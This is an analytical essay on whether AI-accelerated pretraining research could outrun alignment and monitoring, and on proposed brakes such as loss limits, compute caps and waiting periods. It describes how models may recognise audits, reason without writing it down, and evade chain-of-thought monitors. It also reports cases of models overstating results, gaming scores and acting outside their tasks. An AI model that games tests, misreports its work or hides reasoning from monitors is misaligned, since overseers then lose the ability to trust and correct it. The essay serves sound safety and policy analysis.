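If a company's models improve twice as fast and nothing else has changed, it must have sped up its researchers more than twofold. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both better methods and larger training runs. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If training runs keep growing as before, methods must now contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before.

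Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that:

progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays on its old path, tripling progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so she suggests that today's figure may be around ten.

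Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that computing power for experiments would not stay on its old path, because once AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Cotra's formula, if computing power for experiments also triples relative to its old path, labour only has to triple instead of growing ninefold. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. METR excludes faster growth in *training* runs, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the extra chips would run experiments.

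The disagreement is partly about how to divide credit between AI and the extra chips. If AI made those chips worth buying, it deserves some credit for what they produced. But the division matters for 2027, because a speed-up that depends on both agents and chips will slow down when chips run short, however good the agents become.

Other evidence gives a wide range for how much faster researchers now work:

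| Evidence | Company | Implied speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of research and development work in August | Anthropic | 1.35 times, if AI sped up nothing else |
| Median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of frontier agents | OpenAI | About 1.7 times |
| Cotra's calculation from METR's estimate | Anthropic | 4–9 times, perhaps 10 |
| Informal staff polls in October | Anthropic | 12 times |

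The first two figures in the last column are calculated from numbers that The Rundown AI reports. Anthropic weights work by the human time it takes, and says that Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude's share was 26%, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no human time, people could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as much. The true gain is probably larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%. However, Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these numbers.

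OpenAI's survey asked 101 people about a hypothetical trade of teammates for agents. A team of ten that would accept a cut to six must expect those six to produce about as much as ten did before, or 1.7 times as much each. People may have answered cautiously because they like their colleagues, but anyone who believed that agents made them 12 times as productive should have been willing to give up more than 90% of the team.

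The figure of 12 comes from Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. The four rows cover different questions, companies and models, so an average of them would mean little. A threefold speed-up at Anthropic would fit METR's central estimate if the supply of chips for experiments grew as Tadepalli suggests, and accepting it requires much less trust in the polls than accepting the figure of 12.

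### When models had to invent or investigate

In two outside studies, AI systems tried to do more of the research themselves, and they did poorly in both. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI picked a recent training method, invented by people, that the two models it tested had never seen. It gave the models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to develop a method as good. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 40 to 60, for example, the models' methods would raise it to 43 and 40.4.

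Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. In a laboratory with thousands of agents, that could be worse than failure, because somebody has to check which reported improvements are real.

The test sets a high bar, since the human method was a known success and many capable researchers find nothing when they look for a better one. It also involves only one invention, and stronger models have come out since. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already covered the method. A fair repeat would need a method that was unpublished when the models were trained.

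*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) avoided that problem by using two unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering for both studies, but the questions' original authors rejected the results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard on rival treatments of their own questions. But the original authors were also best placed to recognize a good answer.

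These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's reports. Suppose an agent produces 50 ideas and one is good. Working alone, it may use up its budget on the other 49 and then write up a bad one as a success. A researcher who can spot the good idea will benefit from the same agent and later truthfully credit it with an insight. Codex could therefore have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra even if it would have failed Epoch AI's test.

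### Why busier researchers may not be much faster

Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have made it much easier to try an idea, but the ideas researchers used to skip were presumably less promising. Suppose a team once tested 20 ideas a month and one in ten worked, giving two improvements. With agents it tests 100, but only one in 40 of the extra 80 works. The team now gets four improvements a month, twice as many as before, from five times as many experiments.

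Those experiments also compete for chips. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but the company notes that its computing power had grown a great deal since 2025. Chips still seem to have remained scarce. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest model at the time, to more secure systems. In the following week, chip use for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, so writing more code would not by itself have ended the wait for chips.

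Checking results also takes time, even in mathematics, where false claims are easier to catch than in research on training methods. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This finding and the rapid improvement in OpenAI's success rates together give reason not to treat the July and October results as permanent limits.

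### What a burst in 2027 would take

The evidence indicates that agents already do defined tasks well enough to change how researchers spend their working days, though they are not reliable. They suggest useful ideas when working with experts but have done badly at inventing methods alone. They show little sign of being able to direct a research programme, which means choosing the questions, deciding when to give up and knowing which results to believe.

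A burst in pretraining would require agents to work reliably on defined tasks and good ideas to arrive faster than they do now. People could keep directing the research. The ideas could come from agents or from people who can finally test ideas they already had. If coding got faster but the supply of ideas stayed the same, researchers would soon be testing their weaker ones. AI's ability to suggest ideas and people's ability to pick the good ones are therefore the main uncertainty about 2027. The best evidence that this has started to change is the credit given to Codex for GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from a few interviews.

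Higher agent bills, longer running times or strong scores on short research tasks in 2027 would be weak evidence that a burst had begun. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR's pilot study, forecasters agreed that AI beating people on day-long tasks would give them little new information, since many already expected it by 2027. They gave more weight to a hypothetical result in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Given that result, superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%.

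Pretraining itself would provide a better sign. A developer could use Davidson's calculation to measure the efficiency gain from methods alone, on a training run of fixed size. If efficiency normally triples in a year, it grows about 1.7-fold in six months, so a threefold gain in six months would be twice the usual pace. Larger data centres could not explain that gain, because the size of the run would not have changed. A second threefold gain in the next six months would make a backlog of old ideas a less likely explanation. The developer would then need to retrain the model without the ideas that came from agents. If most of the extra gain disappeared, AI-driven research would have begun to speed up pretraining in the way Pachocki describes.

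## Whether alignment and monitoring could keep pace

Pachocki's case for limits depends on his expectation that safety research will not speed up as much as pretraining. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, Pachocki wrote in November that alignment and monitoring would probably fall behind. He also expected present methods of auditing models to become less effective, and models to notice more often when developers are testing or training them. 虎嗅网 puts this slightly more mildly, saying only that safety work would find it hard to keep up. Both versions give a judgement rather than a measurement. Pachocki had explained much of his reasoning in September, in *An Alien Mind*.

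### How developers train for alignment

Pachocki separates goal alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what someone has asked of it, from value alignment, which means that it keeps to general principles even when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it meets a situation unlike any in its training. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. He wants future systems to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, which is hard to test because a test is itself a form of supervision.

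Developers use two main kinds of method. One rewards good behaviour during reinforcement learning. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written specification or "constitution", and the training program makes the approved actions more likely. Pachocki writes that this can be very effective in the average case, but its effectiveness depends on how many kinds of situation the graders covered and how well the model generalises to the rest. In this year's security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but still took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

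The other family relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Developers write training texts meant to encourage aligned behaviour, or focus the model on the part of its pretraining data that already shows such behaviour. This can fail when they then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, because the model can learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another developer's model were probably an example.

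Faster progress would worsen both weaknesses. Users give stronger models tasks that differ more from anything in their training, and developers push them towards harder objectives. Pachocki also says that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore considers the ability to check alignment by experiment arguably even more important than the training methods.

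### Audits that models can recognise

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, auditors will underestimate how often it misbehaves. In the simplest case, it behaves perfectly in every test it recognises:

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time in real use but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured failure rate will be 1%. If its successor recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will be 0.1%, a tenfold improvement with no change in behaviour in real use.

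Recognising a test doesn't always change what a real model does, and auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work. But test recognition could still raise safety scores while making them weaker evidence of safety, and faster development would leave auditors less time to notice.

### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to check its models. In reinforcement learning, the company rewards the result and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning that led to it. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for keeping a bad plan out of its written reasoning, where a monitor can find it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable.

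*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, called monitoring a model's chain of thought a unique opportunity for safety. It also warned that the opportunity might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only its actions. It also found that the best models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

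OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is the source of the November finding that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. The paper concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

This is the strongest evidence for Pachocki's premise, but OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies. A model that can work something out silently won't necessarily use that ability to misbehave, but developers can no longer be sure that it would have to write down any plan complicated enough to be dangerous. Pachocki co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent check on his argument. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence from outside OpenAI that points the same way, and asks every leading developer to publish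 this relationship for its own models.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how informative it is about the model's own output. For example, a reader who sees only the question might give the model's answer a probability of 0.2, while a reader who also sees the reasoning might give it 0.8. The reader's surprise, measured as the negative natural log of the probability, falls from 1.61 to 0.22, so the reasoning scores 1.39. If the reasoning left the probability at 0.2, it would score zero.

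Bakker and Anwar chose three test models because they were hard to monitor, and the training made all three easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from ordinary models. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. But it does reward the model based on its reasoning, which OpenAI has tried to avoid. Developers would also need to repeat the result on their largest models before relying on it.

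Developers could also give up some efficiency to make models easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. A limit on pretraining loss would push companies toward longer reasoning, because they would have to get more of their progress from written reasoning.

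### The case that safety research will keep up

The systems that speed up pretraining research can also work on alignment. In September, OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, but added that such benefits don't make rapid recursive self-improvement desirable. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely intertwined with general AI progress. For example, training models on human feedback was key to the early assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't possible until models wrote out their reasoning. Slowing general progress could therefore delay some safety advances too.

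An experiment at Anthropic shows how large the gain could be. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), the company gave agents running on Claude an open problem in alignment, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

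gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

If a weak model scores 60 and a strong one could reach 80 with perfect teaching, a method that gets the strong model to 75 has recovered 75% of the gap. Two Anthropic researchers recovered 23% in seven days. Nine agents then recovered 97% after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

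On new data, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. It brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system. Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and people had to catch them. Even so, the agents made more progress in a week, at low cost, than specialists did in the same time on a real alignment question.

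But Anthropic had chosen a question that could be scored automatically. Pachocki expects alignment to fall behind because current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify, and the automatic score removed that disadvantage. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research on questions that can be scored numerically, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model will keep its values in situations nobody thought to score.

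Recent models also give some grounds for optimism. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to advances OpenAI had worked on for a long time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most models at the time "pretty well aligned" and thought the values of his favourite, Claude 3 Opus, might compare well with those of a typical person. If alignment has improved as models grew far more capable, it isn't obvious why the next generation should be different.

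Hubinger was still very worried about future models. Pachocki wrote that progress in alignment might not sufficiently *outstrip* progress in intelligence, so steady improvement alone would not meet his standard. Equal progress may not be enough, partly because companies may use newer models more. If a new model fails half as often but companies give it ten times as many tasks, the number of failures rises fivefold. A more capable model can also do more harm with each failure.

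OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is evidence that testing can find a problem and that a company under heavy commercial pressure will act on the result, but it can't show how many problems the tests missed.

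OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which the company had released only to a limited group of its own staff. During this limited use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This kind of repair works if the first failures are small enough to learn from and if there is time to learn from them before a much stronger model replaces the one that failed.

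Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks that better graders, and fixes for models that game their rewards, will help for the next few model generations (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the speed-up. On this view, present methods could get developers safely through the loss range that worries Pachocki, which may be only a generation or two away, and still fail later.

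### Why relative speed matters

Suppose an advance in monitoring would take 18 months at today's pace of research. If AI doubled that pace, the advance would take nine months. If the next increase in AI capabilities were four months away, the advance would still come five months too late.

| Speed of monitoring research | Advance ready in | Wait needed if the window is four months away |
|---|---|---|
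| Today's | 18 months | 14 months |
| Doubled | 9 months | 5 months |
| Tripled | 6 months | 2 months |
| 4.5 times | 4 months | None |

Amdahl's law applies here too. If watching how a monitor performs in ordinary use takes six of the 18 months, and AI can't shorten that, doubling the speed of everything else reduces the total to 12 months.

If AI sped up monitoring and pretraining research equally, monitoring's delay would shorten, but pretraining would advance just as far during it. Suppose the monitoring advance needs 18 months and the window is 12 months away, so monitoring will be six months late. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, monitoring will take nine months and the window will be six months away, which cuts the delay to three months. But pretraining will advance as far in those three months as it would have in the original six. For monitoring to be ready in time,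 its research would have to speed up at least 1.5 times as much as pretraining research does.

The conclusion also depends heavily on when the window opens. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, it could open early next year. At the older rate, it would open in about a year and a half, leaving ample time for an advance that takes nine months. Some of the necessary work is presumably already under way. But a burst in 2027 would come before the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes will help solve alignment.

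Companies can speed up safety work relative to their other research by giving it more resources. If monitoring gets a tenth of a company's researchers and chips, raising its share to a fifth doubles its resources and cuts everything else by only 11%. Progress wouldn't double, because the extra people would start with less promising ideas, but the shift is favourable while safety's share is small. A company can also delay model development until safety work catches up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security as guiding how fast the company develops models. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly be the bottleneck for AI progress in general, but that would be true only if companies wait for it.

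### What a successor would have to pass

In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that developers must be able to "robustly align and control" superintelligent systems before deploying them. The statement doesn't define "robustly", so almost anyone could agree to it. For a limit to work, it needs a milestone that a developer could try and fail to reach.

As a possible successor to today's monitors, Pachocki wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with activation monitoring, which examines the numbers inside the network as it runs. This could catch reasoning that the model never writes down. He also mentions "confessions", in which a model learns to report its own lapses. OpenAI already uses several layers of monitoring internally, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes checking them against recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic.

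Some of the tests exist as well. In April Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI that included Pachocki, released most of the data from the company's monitorability tests, with code for scoring them. The tests come in three kinds, set out in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some change one thing in the model's instructions and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change affected its behaviour. Others ask whether the monitor can work out how the model reached its answer, or whether the answer has a particular property, such as being harmful. The score is:

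g-mean² = share of bad cases flagged × share of innocent cases passed

A monitor that flags 95% of bad cases and passes 98% of innocent ones scores 0.93, while one that flags everything scores zero because it passes no innocent cases.

Even with a score of 0.93, this monitor could be useless in a company that runs agents all day. If 100 out of a million sessions were bad, it would catch 95 of them but also raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 210 would be genuine. A milestone therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms, based on how many the company's staff can investigate.

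| Part of a milestone | Illustrative requirement | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours to detect | A list agreed before testing, including deception and leaving the authorised task | A developer can't choose the easy cases afterwards |
| Missed cases | Fewer than 1% | One serious miss could be enough |
| False alarms | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions | People must be able to investigate them all |
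| Unwritten reasoning | The same results when the model writes no reasoning | This is where the present monitors are weakest |
| Unfamiliar failures | Cases that the monitor's builders have never seen | The failures OpenAI found in July were new to its tests |

The thresholds are only examples, but they illustrate how much testing a milestone would take. If a monitor catches all 59 bad cases in a test, that is evidence, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5%. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299 cases without a miss. The cases must also be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests, and varied enough that the 299 aren't, for example, small variations on 20 cases.

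Developers would also have to decide which model the monitor must pass its tests on. A monitor that works on a model with a loss of 0.76 may not work on one with a loss of 0.70, so passing tests on the current model isn't enough to justify training the next. Developers could stop the next pretraining run at the limit, put a copy of the partly trained model through reinforcement learning, and test the monitor on that copy. This would take weeks of work and a good deal of computing power each time, but the copy would be much closer than the current model to the one the monitor will be used on.

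## The rival answers to the warning: shared limits, other brakes, or none

Rapid improvements in training methods would let a developer build a much stronger model with the chips it already has. An answer to Pachocki's warning is useful only if it still works when that happens, and several current proposals might not. Some limit the models that developers train but not the search for better methods.

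### A limit on loss or a limit on computing power

Sam Altman hoped that developers could agree on common limits of the kind Pachocki proposed. Ajeya Cotra of METR was also pleased, and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in comments collected by Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz asked every leading developer, including Google, to publish its scores. He doesn't mind if outsiders can't compare companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters more.

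Their best argument is that the usual alternative, a cap on computing power, doesn't account for gains in efficiency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations of computing power, each a single addition or multiplication, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Suppose a developer has reached a loss of 0.76 with 10²⁶ operations, and new methods then make training ten times as efficient. Under the loss formula given earlier, with an exponent of 0.15, another run of the same size would reach about 0.71 if the floor is 0.60, or 0.63 if it is 0.30. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow that run, but a loss limit of 0.72 would in either case stop it before it finished.

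Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave this argument strong support on 4 December. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

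Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. This would cover more models now, but the effect would fade as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If AI doubles the pace of research, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year, the same drop will take about one year. Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. A loss limit doesn't weaken as efficiency improves, because it applies to the result of pretraining, however the developer achieved it.

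### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that developers need shared measures. But he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't capture what happens in reinforcement learning. The table combines the losses OpenAI published with scores on Anthropic's capability index, AECI, as 机器之心 reports them.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
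|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. This kind of limit has the same weakness when applied to Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's test, yet their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

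In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a loss limit by comparing reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good base models, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a loss limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

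But a loss limit would matter more during a burst. Suppose pretraining and later training each contribute one unit of progress a year. A limit that stops pretraining progress then halves the total. If better methods triple pretraining's contribution, the total rises to four units, and the same limit cuts it by three-quarters. Kaplan's figures show that a loss limit can't stop AI progress in general, but Pachocki's warning is about pretraining, where the limit would have most of its effect.

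Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. Near the end of pretraining, they usually shrink the adjustments to the model's internal numbers, which lowers the loss. A developer could skip some of this shrinking and still get an equally strong model after reinforcement learning. It could also train the model partly on another objective, or use text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of predicting one token at a time. Developers need not be cheating deliberately, because a limit makes ordinary decisions that happen to raise the measured loss attractive.

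Such changes would barely reduce the developer's revenue, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Lowering a capability score is harder, since the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the tests. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan thinks scrutiny from regulators might deter gaming. An outside tester with access to the base model could also undo the first trick by finishing the training in a standard way before measuring the loss, but novel training objectives would be harder to handle.

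He also worries that a pretraining limit could push companies to take a small, cheap base model and put it through very intensive reinforcement learning, or even to move some next-token prediction into that later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in one is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw, and more intensive training strengthens the habit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents.

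Kaplan supports this with an automated alignment audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from weakest to strongest base model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Models trained from stronger base models appeared to be better aligned. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. Haiku's and Fable's scores differ by only 16%. If the score behaves like a failure rate, Fable acts well whenever it recognises a test, and Haiku never recognises one, then Fable would need to recognise just 16% of the tests to produce the whole gap.

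Pachocki has the opposite worry, that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI found this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. But he replies that the monitoring models will also improve with pretraining. For now, the evidence for Pachocki's worry is stronger than a comparison of four models whose result has another plausible explanation. Even without that comparison, though, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 is reason enough to expect that a limit on pretraining alone would shift money and chips to reinforcement learning.

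### What Kaplan would measure as well

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track several other things alongside it. They would register a burst in pretraining at different times:

| Measure | When a developer can take it | What a burst would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | It would fall unusually fast |
| Capability index | After later training | It would rise, but so would gains in reinforcement learning |
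| Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring | After later training | Unknown, since a stronger model may or may not be better at hiding |
| How far AI speeds up AI research, and how much people still take part | At any time | It would probably rise before the burst |

The last measure is the most useful addition for Pachocki's purposes, because the other three can change only after someone has trained a better model. Anthropic had already begun to publish such figures in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research and development, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A high share of AI-led work would be a reason to look closely at the research, but it would not prove that a burst had begun.

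A limit based on AECI would restrict Anthropic first, which counts against the suspicion that Kaplan prefers it for commercial reasons. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November scores 186.3. The comparison slightly favours Claude because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the form available to the public.

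### Discoveries that pile up behind a limit

Lorica highlights the point in Anthropic's reply that a loss limit restricts the models a company trains but doesn't stop its researchers from looking for better methods. Their discoveries would pile up, and the company could use them all at once when the limit moved.

Suppose developers hold at a loss of 0.72 for a year. When they resume, a training run with the same number of operations would reach these levels:

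| Efficiency gained during the year | New loss if the floor is 0.60 | New loss if the floor is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, the usual pace | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 9-fold, twice the usual pace | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The first new model after a year of AI-driven research could fall within the range that worries Pachocki or far below it, and safety researchers would have no intermediate models to study. If gw is right about OpenAI's stalled pretraining, something similar has already happened once by accident, when two years of unused methods went into a single model.

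A series of limits would reduce the danger. If the next limit were at 0.70, a developer could use the backlog to reach it in one step, but could go no further until it met another milestone. A freeze that ended on a fixed date would not offer this protection. Even with a series of limits, a company that broke the agreement could move quickly, because its stored-up methods would already let it train a much better model cheaply. A leak would give the same knowledge to companies that had never joined the agreement.

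### Limiting the computing power used for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing the research itself. Each company would log how it uses all its chips and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Small experiments would count towards the total, unlike under a cap on a single training run, an approach that McCandlish's disclosure did much to discredit.

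The effect can be roughly estimated with Cotra's earlier formula, in which progress in methods depends equally on research labour and experiments. If all the affected chips run experiments, cutting their share from 66% to 20% slows progress to 55% of its old pace. If AI then makes research labour ten times as productive, progress runs at 1.7 times the old pace, compared with 3.2 times without the cut. The cap would not prevent a burst, but it would make one much weaker, and fewer discoveries would accumulate.

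Its weak point is deciding what counts as capabilities research. A company could describe a new reinforcement learning task as safety work when the task mainly makes the model a better programmer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic system of logs isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown. With stronger auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6% of total computing power, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which would weaken the cap but leave most of the reduction in place.

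### Amodei's waits between models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the loop at another point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow improvements in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for American legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, and government power to block dangerous training or releases.

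The part most relevant to Pachocki's warning is a "waiting period", perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to stop short of full recursive self-improvement without banning the routine help that AI has given researchers for years.

A wait sets research back by less than its full length, because the company can go on using its previous model:

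delay = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, a 75-day wait delays progress by 25 days. If it would make research three times as fast, the delay is 50 days. The rule therefore slows research more when a new model is a larger advance, as one would want in a burst. But it doesn't restrict models that have already completed their wait. If one of those found a much better training method, the company could use it immediately. Only the model trained with that method would have to wait before joining the research, so Amodei's rule is better suited to preventing one burst from leading to another than to preventing the first.

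Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what such steps would achieve:

| Step | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
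| A 14-day wait, used throughout the speed-up | About 2 weeks for the superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The first figure is small because research continues during the delay. At the usual pace, training becomes about 13% more efficient in six weeks, so the later run starts with better methods. Lifland thinks 2–3 days slightly underestimates the effect, and his group's forecasts have needed large revisions this year. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic may gain by using the time for security and alignment work. Even so, delaying one training run does little to limit a burst if research on training methods continues.

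The figures for the longer wait are generous, since they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. A company under the real rule would have reason to describe each new model as only slightly better than the last. Investors seemed untroubled by Anthropic's own steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

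### The case for a halt

Lifland welcomes the waits but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal to slow down. If the talks failed because China's leaders were determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

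Lifland's argument rests on how long alignment will take. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. Neither a 90-day wait nor a limit that lifts once monitors are somewhat better would provide that much time.

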